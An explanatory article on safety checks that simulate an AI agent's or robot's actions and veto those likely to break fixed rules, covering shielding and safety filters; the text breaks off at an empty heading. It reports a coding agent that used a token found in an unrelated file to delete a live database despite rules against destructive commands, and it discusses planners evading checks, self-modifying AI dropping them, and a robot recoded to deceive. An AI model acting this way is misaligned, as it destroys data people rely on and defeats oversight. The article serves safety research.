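# Checking an AI's planned actions against fixed rules by simulating their outcomes first

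## The proposal and how it works

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands on a server or moving a robot arm, to reach a goal a person gave it. One proposal for making agents safe adds a check before each action. The system predicts what the action would lead to, compares the prediction with fixed rules, and refuses the action if it would probably break one of them.

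The idea draws on 1940s science fiction and 1990s AI research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave it a general framework and argued that safety-critical AI needs three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies evidence that the system's effects are acceptable. By 2026 several groups had built versions of the check for agents that run on language models.

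### The loop

The planner proposes candidate actions to reach the goal. The world model is a simulator or a learned predictor that predicts what would probably follow if a candidate action were taken in the present situation. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the next state of the environment, given the current state and the action. Applying the model repeatedly gives predictions further into the future, and the horizon is how far ahead they go.

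A rule is a fixed constraint on outcomes or actions that the planner may not break, even to achieve its goal. The specification is the set of rules written in a form a machine can apply, and a violation is an outcome that breaks one of them.

1. The planner proposes one or more candidate actions.
2. The world model predicts the possible outcomes of each candidate, with their probabilities, as far as the horizon.
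3. The check applies the specification to those outcomes and adds up the probability of a violation.
4. If the total exceeds the threshold, the highest probability at which an action may still go ahead, the check vetoes the action.
5. The planner carries out the remaining candidate that best serves the goal. If none remains, the system takes its fallback, which may be to do nothing, to ask a person, or to propose new candidates.

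In symbols, the planner may choose only from this set:

allowed actions = { a : P(violation | a, world model) ≤ threshold }

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives one way to compute the probability of a violation. The world model supplies the probability of each possible next state, and the specification supplies the probability that the state counts as harm. The method multiplies the two for each state and adds the products. The probability that a state counts as harm is 0 or 1 if the rule is precise, and somewhere in between if its wording leaves doubt.

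*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) implements the loop for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model serves as the world model. For each candidate action, it predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-run effect on the task, then lists the safety policies the action would breach. A fixed function turns that list into a risk score that measures severity, so the threshold limits severity rather than probability. The planner picks from the candidates at or below the threshold. If there are none, it receives an explanation of what would go wrong, revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of rounds. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, classes such designs as "world model as verifier" because the prediction determines whether the agent executes, replaces or revises an action it has already proposed.

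### A worked example

Suppose an agent must free space on a company's server. The rule is "no unrecoverable loss of customer data", and the threshold is 1%. The planner proposes three actions.

| Candidate action | Space freed | Predicted probability of a violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 800 GB | 5% | Veto |
| Move old files to an archive | 300 GB | 0.2% | Allow; the planner chooses this |
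| Delete temporary files | 90 GB | 0.01% | Allow |

Deleting the backups frees the most space and destroys nothing in use at the time. But the world model predicts a 5% chance that the live database will fail before the next full backup. A failure in that interval would lose the data permanently, so the probability of a violation is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1, or 5%, which is five times the threshold. The other two candidates pass. The planner chooses the archive because it frees 300 GB, while deleting temporary files frees only 90 GB. Deleting temporary files is twenty times safer, but the planner ranks actions under the threshold only by how well they serve the goal.

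The two allowed actions together free only 390 GB, so if the task calls for 500 GB, the planner must find another candidate or hand the problem back to a person. The result depends on the threshold as much as on the predictions. At 0.1%, the check would allow deleting only the temporary files, and at 0.005% it would veto everything and the fallback would take over.

The result of the check also depends on how far ahead the world model simulates. A one-minute simulation would show almost no risk in deleting the backups, since the live database would very probably still be there a minute later.

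Even with perfect probabilities, the check makes two kinds of error. A missed violation is an action that the check allows and that then breaks a rule, as about one archive move in 500 would. A false veto is the refusal of an action that would have broken no rule. If deleting backups has a 5% risk of breaking a rule, nineteen out of twenty vetoes on it are false. A designer who sets the threshold at 1% accepts these nineteen false vetoes to prevent one violation.

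Doing nothing also carries risk, since a full disk can corrupt a database. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow for this in their design for a "Scientist AI", a predictor they hope to train without goals of its own. Their check uses abstention as the baseline, comparing the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. If acting raises the odds by more than a threshold, the system withholds its output, which can trigger a safe fallback. For example, if leaving the disk full has a 0.1% chance of losing data, moving the old files doubles the odds of loss, deleting the backups multiplies them by about 53, and deleting the temporary files cuts them to a tenth.

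### How the check differs from other safeguards

A list of forbidden commands checks the text of a command. The same delete command can remove a temporary file or the only copy of a customer's records, so a list that ignores context must block both or allow both. However, lists and similar gates take little computation and need no forecast. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a home-built assistant in which ordinary code holds every operation that changes data until the user confirms it. Any tool without a read-only label is treated as one that changes data. The drawback is that a harmless note waits for approval just as a mass deletion does, and the assistant cannot change anything in the background.

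A penalty inside the goal is more like the check and easier to confuse with it. It lowers the planner's score for each expected violation, and the planner maximises the total. If the penalty for certain loss of customer data equals 20,000 GB of disk space, deleting the backups scores 800 − 0.05 × 20,000 = −200, the archive scores 300 − 40 = 260, and the temporary files score 90 − 2 = 88. The planner chooses the archive, as before. But if the backups take up 8,000 GB, deleting them scores 7,000 at the same 5% risk, and the planner chooses that instead. The rule would still veto the deletion, however large the backups were.

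Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a parallel argument about training neural networks. A fixed penalty determines how much better performance can offset violations of a requirement, but it doesn't specify the resulting level of compliance. A language model that must give no unsafe responses may still learn to give a few if they make it modestly more helpful. Lowering a penalty can also look like routine tuning, whereas anyone who reads the specification can see when a stated limit has been loosened. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences and concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve. A 1% threshold also tolerates some risk, but it fixes the amount per action beforehand, regardless of the size of the reward.

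Training a model to behave well changes which actions the planner tends to propose, and written instructions aim to do the same. Both leave the final choice with the planner, while the check applies to every action the planner proposes, regardless of who trained it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the Scientist AI idea, proposes using the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems, including powerful agents. A developer can combine training with the check, and a well-trained planner will propose fewer actions that the check has to veto.

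This distinction depends on the power to veto. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models with predictions that the planner could ignore and with ones that could block an action. On digital office work, optional predictions left two models less compliant with the safety constraints than no prediction, while blocking improved all four. On simulated household tasks, blocking gave mixed results.

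### Commands that look harmless

Predicting outcomes is useful mainly because a command that looks reasonable can do damage later. Chen and colleagues give two examples. An agent that deletes old log files tidies the disk but makes a future audit impossible. An agent that changes a computer's system-wide version of the Python programming language to get one project running breaks other services that depend on the old version, and fixing this may require reinstalling the system. A safeguard that checks each action only against the current screen would probably allow both.

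In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's live database while trying to fix a problem with its credentials. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version where mistakes don't affect customers. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume belonged to the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports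 that the outage lasted 30 hours.

Crane had configured explicit safety rules that prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone asked for them, according to Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, but these rules did not prevent the deletion. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, reports that on Railway's side the token was valid, so the company's interface ran the deletion at once, as it would have for any deployment script, and offered no way to undo it. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to the interface that the agent had used.

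Unlike the damage in Chen and colleagues' examples, the damage here was immediate, but it also depended on what the volume held, which the command did not state. A check could have stopped the deletion only if its world model had included that information. Abdelwahab observes that agents often get the difference between test and live systems wrong, and a world model with the same error would have predicted a harmless clean-up. A narrower token or a confirmation step could have prevented the deletion without any prediction.

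### From Asimov to Weld and Etzioni

The idea of a rule that outranks orders became famous through fiction. Isaac Asimov and his editor John W. Campbell formulated the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940, according to Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), and Asimov published them in the 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. Many of the stories are about the laws' ambiguities. Clarke points out that almost any action carries some risk to someone, so a useful robot must judge how much risk to tolerate. In Asimov's first robot story, for example, a robot knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a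 tractor.

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) treated the fictional law as a research problem. They asked AI researchers four questions. How should harm be formalised? How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an unmanageable amount of computation? How should it resolve a conflict between its goal and the need to avoid harm? When should it prevent a human from harming herself?

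One of Weld and Etzioni's scenarios resembles both the worked example and the later PocketOS case. A software agent is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Weld and Etzioni wrote formal rules that would make the agent archive the files first or refuse the order. They also considered making an agent prove each action harmless in a general logic of time, but rejected this as computationally intractable. Their own method assumes that the agent knows the starting situation completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly predictable effects, so the check needs no probabilities or threshold.

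### Predicting, specifying and keeping the check sound

Real environments break all three assumptions, starting with accurate prediction. Wang and colleagues describe a robot whose model no longer accounts for a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may have no time left to stop. Searching for the best action makes such errors more dangerous, because the search favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. Average accuracy can hide these errors. Zhao and colleagues found that models could predict well overall, since most actions are harmless, and still miss many of the risky ones. They also found that the models' performance often declined over longer horizons.

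The rules are hard to specify even when the predictions are right. Railway says PocketOS got its data back, so the deletion did not break a rule against unrecoverable loss of customer data. But PocketOS's customers still had a 30-hour outage. A broader rule against harm would cover the outage, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally in general.

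The check must be shown to work and must keep working. Any proof holds only relative to the world model, which should, by Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The planner may also find a way around the check. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that steers towards unusual states in which harm occurs but the system records none. An AI that changes its own code or builds its replacement may also produce a successor that runs the check with different rules or doesn't run it at all.

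## Robots that simulate each move before making it

Twenty years after Weld and Etzioni's paper, a group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory programmed a robot to simulate its possible next moves, along with the motion of everyone nearby, before making a move. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) call this mechanism a consequence engine in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They tested it on e-pucks, small wheeled robots made for research and teaching.

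### The consequence engine

The engine runs beside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. Twice a second it goes through the same cycle:

1. A tracking system reports the position and heading of every robot, and the engine sets its simulator to match.
2. The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, plays out each candidate move for ten seconds, including what the other robots would do in that time.
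3. An evaluator scores the danger in each simulated outcome, both for the robot and for the others.
4. A separate layer of logic applies the rule to these scores and passes the result to the controller, which makes the move.

The simulator, Stage, ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing produced 300 seconds of simulation, enough for 30 moves of ten seconds each. In ten seconds the other robots travelled about 70 cm, and the robot with the engine could travel up to a metre.

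In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield explains that the consequence engine inhibits bad moves and leaves the controller to choose among the rest. The designer decides what counts as bad, such as moves that are unsafe for the robot, harmful to a person, or forbidden by an industrial standard.

The simulator ran on a laptop linked to the robot by WiFi, and a motion-capture system supplied positions that the robot could not sense. The team also programmed the map in advance, so the robot could not respond to changes in the arena.

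### The hole in the ground

Winfield and colleagues explain their rule with a thought experiment. A robot and a human are both heading for a dangerously deep hole, and the robot has four possible moves. The evaluator gives each outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (very dangerous), and a low-speed collision scores 4.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
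| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe; human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe; human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects a move that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the move with the lowest danger to the human. Here the human's danger scores differ (10, 10, 4 and 10), so the robot must take the move that scores 4. It goes ahead right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. If she were not there, the same rule would have it turn left or stand still, the two moves that pose no danger to it.

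A simple veto would do worse in this case. If it rejected every move that scored above 3 for danger to the human, it would reject all four, and the obvious fallback of standing still would let her fall. The rule avoids this because it ranks the moves, so it always returns at least one. It can also send the robot somewhere its controller had not chosen, which a veto cannot do. But the ranking counts the robot's own score only when the human's scores are equal. Applied literally, it would send the robot into the hole to spare a person one point of danger. The simulator also produces only one outcome per move, which the rule treats as certain.

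On the real robot, Winfield and colleagues replaced the four moves with a 6-by-5 grid of destinations around the hole, which they scored with a formula. One term drew the robot towards its goal, and a stronger term drew it towards any robot that the simulation showed to be in danger. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. A second e-puck played the human. It could avoid obstacles, but it had no simulation engine and no information about the hole.

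When alone, the robot with the engine steered around the hole in every run. When the "human" robot was heading for the hole, the first robot left its route and drove into the "human" robot's path. This triggered the "human" robot's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole every time. The first robot then continued to its goal.

### Two robots in danger

The team then added a second "human". Both started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (Winfield, *Experiments designing an ethical robot*, Robohub, 2014).

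In those 14 runs, the robot had enough time to save one "human". The videos showed it setting off towards one, turning almost at once towards the other, and losing the seconds it needed to reach either. The engine chooses again every half second and keeps no record of which "human" it was going to help. When the two are in almost equally urgent danger, a small change in position can switch which one it puts first. The robot can therefore make the right choice for the positions at each moment and still save neither.

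Many of the successes were due to chance. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other, and the robot reached the first one before the two could tie.

*Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) describes one possible remedy, having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, as "just as bad". Such a robot might keep chasing someone who had already stopped. The team also chose not to add a rule for deciding whom to save, because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. The failures therefore had two causes, since the rules did not cover ties and the loop kept no record of earlier decisions. A tie-break such as "save the nearer one" might not have stopped the wavering, because the engine would have recalculated who was nearer every half second.

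### The corridor

The hole experiments showed that the engine could work, but they did not measure its drawbacks. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, had an e-puck cross a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide while five other robots moved randomly inside it. The rule was that no other robot should come within 22 cm of the crossing robot. They ran the experiment 54 times with the engine and 54 times with only the robot's infrared sensors, using the same starting positions for both.

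| Average over 54 runs | Sensors only | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Time to cross | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Simulations per cycle | 0 | 9.1 |

The engine cut the time spent violating the distance rule by more than 90%, but the crossing took about 60% longer. The sensors alone already prevented collisions, so the improvement was in keeping a distance and is little evidence of whether the engine prevents crashes.

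The engine enforced the rule by subtracting a penalty from the score of every move it predicted would break the rule. The penalty was typically 100 times the highest score a move could earn for progress along the corridor, so no amount of progress could make up for it. If every move would break the rule, however, the robot had no fallback and still took the one with the highest score.

Blum and colleagues also ran the experiment 88 times entirely in simulation, where the engine reduced the time in violation from 22.3% to 0.35%. The real robots' 2.0% is about six times as high. In the simulated runs, the same program produced both the predictions and the events, so the engine's model of the world was almost exactly right.

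Simulating further ahead did not always help, because prediction errors grew with time and a long enough simulation finds danger on almost every path, which would leave the robot unable to move. The team therefore simulated each move between 7.5 and 15 seconds ahead, increasing this time by half after a safe prediction and reducing it by a fifth after a dangerous one. The engine also left out other robots and destinations outside an area around the robot, so it needed only about nine simulations per cycle.

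The engine assumed that the other robots would keep moving in a straight line unless something blocked them. This assumption can fail when the other robot has an engine too. In *The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield describes two such robots approaching each other like people on a pavement. In 10% to 20% of the simulated trials, each robot turned into the other's new path, and in one case each turned five times before they got past each other.

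### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. An "Ethical Layer" on top of the robot's controller checks the controller's proposed actions about once a second. It evaluates at most five destinations: two fixed locations in the arena, one of which the experimenters designate as dangerous, and three points where the robot could intercept the "human", again played by a second robot. The layer estimates where the "human" is going from the direction of its gaze.

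For each destination, the simulator predicts where both robots will end up. It then turns their distance from the dangerous location, d metres, into a safety score:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous location and 0.92 half a metre away. If the human's score is 0.75 or less, which means the human would end up within about 36 cm of the danger, the value of the move is the human's score. Above 0.75, the value is the robot's own safety score plus a term that rewards obeying an order and penalises ignoring one.

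Vanderelst and Winfield chose this formula to reproduce the priorities of Asimov's laws, and tested it in four situations with the same code.

- With no order and nobody in danger, the robot abandoned its preset dangerous destination and went to the safe one.
- When the "human" told it to go to the dangerous location, it went.
- When the "human" walked towards danger, the robot blocked its path, although this took the robot closer to the danger than the "human" ever came.
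- When it had an order to go elsewhere and the "human" was walking towards danger, it stopped the "human" first and then carried out the order.

To prevent needless switching, the layer also required a move to score at least 0.2 more than the next best before imposing it, but the robot still wavered. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports five trials in which a robot running the same code faced two endangered "humans". In three of them, it started towards one and then turned to the other. The rule compares scores only within a single cycle, so it still gives the robot no memory of what it was doing.

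Some of the experiments touched on Weld and Etzioni's question of when to stop a person from harming herself. The robot called out "danger!", and if the "human" answered "ok, understood", the robot reclassified the "human" from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on, although the physical danger was the same.

### One changed line of code

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two NAO robots could step on either of two floor buttons, one that won a reward and one that brought a penalty. One robot played a human who had to guess which button won the reward. The other, its assistant, had the answer and could do nothing, go to either button or point at either button. The simulator modelled the "human" as going wherever the assistant pointed.

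For each option, the program scored the predicted outcome for the "human" and for the assistant, and one line of code then determined which score the program used.

| What the line maximised | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| The human's outcome | Pointed to the winning button if the "human" was heading for the losing one |
| Its own outcome | Went to the winning button itself, whatever the "human" did |
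| The reverse of the human's outcome | Pointed to the losing button if the "human" was heading for the winning one |

The simulator and the list of options were the same in all three versions. Predicting that the "human" would follow the assistant's advice made the assistant's help and its deception equally effective. A better simulator would make all three robots better at what they do. Prediction can show which actions are harmful, but whether the robot avoids them depends on the evaluation, and therefore on whoever can edit it.

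Reversing the score reversed the behaviour, as expected. The assistant had no task of its own, so the one line served as both its goal and its rule. If a designer keeps the two separate, changing the planner's goal leaves the vetoes in place, and someone would have to alter the specification to remove them. That may not be much harder, since the rule for the hole is only a few lines long. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots verify their rules with a secure server before they can operate, but doubted that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that preventing it requires regulation and legislation.

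In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield calls the helpful version of the robot an "ethical zombie" because it follows rules that its designers hard-coded and cannot justify its decisions afterwards.

### Why it worked

The robots had few moves to consider. The e-pucks tested every point on a grid, while the NAO robots tested only a small selection (*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018). The simulator could handle even 30 moves only because it assumed that the robot would stick to one move for the whole ten seconds. Two moves in succession would give 900 combinations, and simulating ten seconds of each would take 15 seconds of computing, but the engine had only half a second.

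Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, say that testing every move was possible only because the experimental setting was so constrained. In their redesign, the ethical layer generates rescue moves only when the controller's proposals would leave the human in danger. It also logs its decisions and replaces the single score with explicit logical rules, which are easier to verify formally. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had already applied formal verification to the original engine.

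The harm also came quickly. An e-puck moves at no more than about 10 cm per second, so a ten-second simulation covered the whole approach to the hole, and fresh measurements replaced each prediction half a second later. Such a short simulation would not work for harm that builds up over many acceptable steps. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) names the consequence engine as one of its closest forerunners and proposes monitoring a machine's whole course of behaviour by keeping a running total of how far it has departed from what is acceptable. The robot that wavered between two rescues shows why this might be useful, since checking each move separately found nothing wrong.

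The corridor was also unusually easy to simulate. The simulated robots ran the same control code as the real ones, and the motion-capture system located everything with high precision. People are harder to simulate than e-pucks, and Vanderelst and Winfield expect that modelling the human will perhaps be the hardest part of building an ethical robot. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), which also builds on the consequence engine, aims to combine learned perception with symbolic rules for robots that handle objects.

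Finally, the rules were easy to write down. Danger meant a place on a map or a distance below a set minimum, so the engine could measure harm as distance. A four-row table was enough to show what the robot should do about the hole.

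## Computing in advance which actions stay safe

The Bristol robots simulated their moves every half second. When a designer can list every situation a system might get into, a computer can instead work out beforehand which actions to veto in each one and store the answers. Researchers call this shielding and developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a program has to try an action to discover what it does, which is dangerous if the action could drive a car off a cliff.

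In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) computed a shield before training began. The learning program acts as the planner. The shield either gives it a list of allowed actions or lets it choose and then replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement also works on a program that has finished training and has no information about the shield. But a program trained with replacement may keep proposing unsafe actions, even if each proposal is penalized, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

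### A water tank

A shield's world model is usually a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state and, for every state and action, the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

The rules are usually formulas in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "Never reach a bad state" is written as "always, not bad". Any violation of such a rule happens at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it.

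Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A program opens and closes the inlet valve. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and users draw off between 0 and 1 litre per second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The computer finds the safe states by elimination, using only the possible flows and not their probabilities:

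1. Start with every state that breaks no rule.
2. Remove each state in which every action could lead outside the set, assuming the worst possible flow.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The shield blocks any action that could lead out of the remaining set. For example, it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A level of 94 litres breaks no rule, but three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second would fill the tank if nobody drew any water. Every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the system inside it whatever the flow, so the shield always leaves at least one action available.

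The tank's shield took less than a second to compute. In another experiment, a simulated car with a shield never hit a wall during training, while a car without one was still crashing when training ended. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shielded submarine never broke either of the two rules about when to surface, and the shield did not change how well the program played.

### Adding probabilities

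This kind of shield vetoes an action if the model allows any chance of a violation, however small. On a slippery floor or in traffic, that could rule out almost everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore calculated how likely each action was to end in a bad state, assuming that the planner would act as safely as possible afterwards. For a horizon of k steps, the calculation works backwards from the end:

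risk₀(s) = 1 if state s is bad, and 0 otherwise

riskₖ(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × riskₖ₋₁(s′)

riskₖ(s) = the lowest riskₖ(s, a) of any action a, or 1 if s is bad

The shield allows an action if δ × riskₖ(s, a) ≤ riskₖ(s), where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, and at δ = 0 it allows everything.

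Suppose a robot has to get from a start square to a goal without falling into a pit. It can take the stairs, with a 2% risk of falling, or step onto a ledge, which carries no immediate risk. From the ledge it can crawl to the goal with a 5% risk or walk there with a 10% risk. There are four states: start, ledge, goal and pit.

| State | Action | Risk within one step | Risk within two steps | Highest risk allowed (two steps, δ = 0.5) | Result |
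|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Take the stairs | 2% | 2% | 4% | Allow |
| Start | Step onto the ledge | 0% | 5% | 4% | Veto |
| Ledge | Crawl | 5% | 5% | 10% | Allow |
| Ledge | Walk | 10% | 10% | 10% | Allow |

With a horizon of one step, stepping onto the ledge has no risk, so the shield would block the stairs and send the robot onto the ledge. With two steps, the lowest risk on the ledge is 5%, and the calculation uses that number to work out the risk at the start square.

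A fixed threshold of 1% would veto every action in this table. A relative threshold always allows the safest action, which gives the system a fallback even when all its options are bad. But if the robot could also wait at the start without any risk, the lowest risk would be zero. The threshold, being a multiple of the lowest risk, would then be zero too, and the shield would make the robot wait forever.

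The other weakness is that risks compound. At δ = 0.4 the shield allows actions with up to two and a half times the lowest risk, so the robot may step onto the ledge and then walk along it. A robot that does both falls 10% of the time, five times as often as one that takes the stairs. The shield gave the ledge a risk of only 5% because it calculated the risk for a robot that crawls. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. Calculating risks from the worst later choices would prevent this, but it could leave some states with no allowed action.

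They tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, with the rule that no ghost should catch the player. The classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because each dot can be eaten or uneaten. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the team left them out, which reduced the number to about 10¹². They also looked only ten steps ahead, ignored ghosts too far away to matter and calculated the risk from each ghost separately. Computing the shield for the largest maze still took about six hours on a single processor core.

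| Maze | Ghosts | Training games won without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Three or four ghosts can surround the player over more than ten steps, so the shield detects the trap too late. The shield still helped in the largest maze, where the average score rose from −129 to 340.

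*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can solve the compounding problem without some false vetoes. Suppose chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability. Each side has one safe action and one that always ends in a pit, and the total risk may not exceed 50%. A planner that would take the fatal action on only one side stays within the limit, whichever side it is. A shield with no false vetoes therefore has to allow the fatal action on both sides. But then it also allows a planner that takes the fatal action on both sides and falls every time. The shield can't distinguish this planner from the acceptable ones because each run shows the planner's choice on only one side.

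Heck and colleagues built shields that keep the total risk under the limit but veto some actions unnecessarily. One version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds actions the planner tried, as long as the worst planner it would then allow still stays under the limit. They tested it on a power-management task with a 5% limit. Without a shield, a planner that ignored safety reached a bad state 47.9% of the time. A shield that allowed a fixed amount of risk above the minimum vetoed nothing, so this figure didn't change. The new shield reduced it to 4.7% and allowed 84% of the planner's actions, compared with 77% for a shield that tolerated no risk.

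The lowest achievable risk was zero in all four of Heck and colleagues' test environments, so Jansen and colleagues' relative threshold blocked every risky action, whatever the value of δ.

### Keeping a way out

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list all its states. A check that looks only a short way ahead can let the car reach a point where every action is bad. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 65 metres away and needs 40 metres to stop. A check that looks for collisions one second ahead lets the car keep its speed at 65, 45 and 25 metres from the wall. At 5 metres, the car will crash even under full braking, so a veto can't prevent the collision.

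Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, solve this with a predictive safety filter, which allows an action only if a recovery manoeuvre will still be available afterwards. At 65 metres, the car may keep its speed for another second, because it will then have 45 metres left and can still brake. Waiting one more second would leave only 25 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the car brakes at 45 metres and stops 5 metres from the wall.

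At each step, the filter works as follows:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a plan of fixed length that breaks no rule and ends in a "terminal safe set", a group of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, this could be standing still. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the planner's proposal.
3. If the filter finds a plan, the system takes the first action and stores the rest.
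4. If it finds none, the system takes the next action in the stored plan.
5. If the stored plan has run out, the system is already in the terminal safe set and the known controller takes over.

The stored plan ensures that the system always has an acceptable action. Suppose the filter has just found a plan of 20 steps. After the system takes the first step, the other 19 still lead to safety. If the filter then finds no new plan, the system can keep following the old one until it reaches the terminal safe set. This works only if the system starts with a valid plan and the model predicts correctly.

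Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a program learning to swing a simulated pendulum upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185. The terminal safe set consisted of slow movements near the hanging position, where the pendulum needs no control. The program learned the task in eight attempts, or 30 seconds, and stayed within the limit, which it exceeded when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

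To allow for errors in the model, the filter leaves a safety margin that grows along the plan, and it avoids regions where the model is too uncertain. However, in *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the filter works.

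Shields based on probabilities need a fallback too. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally applies a fixed threshold, but if no action passes, it allows actions whose risk is close to the lowest available. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes that a safe enough action always exists, so the designer must choose a threshold that makes this true.

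Requiring a recovery manoeuvre also causes false vetoes. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that many filters check whether the backup manoeuvre would be safe, even though the planner's own course might be safe without it. For example, suppose a car is approaching a level crossing, where it must never stop, and its only backup is to brake. A filter that tests braking one moment from now may find that the car would stop on the tracks, and refuse to let it continue. A method called gatekeeper also tests braking at later moments, so it can let the car continue if braking after the crossing would be safe. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the planner alone whenever the simpler filter does, and sometimes when it doesn't.

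The choice of fallback affects performance as well as safety. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note that shields commonly pick a safe action at random or hand over to a fixed controller. Their shield instead simulates the safe actions and uses the results to choose among them. In grid worlds, simulating even a short way ahead could be enough to find the best path.

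On a computer, an undo period such as Railway's can act as the recovery manoeuvre, provided that someone notices the mistake in time.

### Shields that learn their world model

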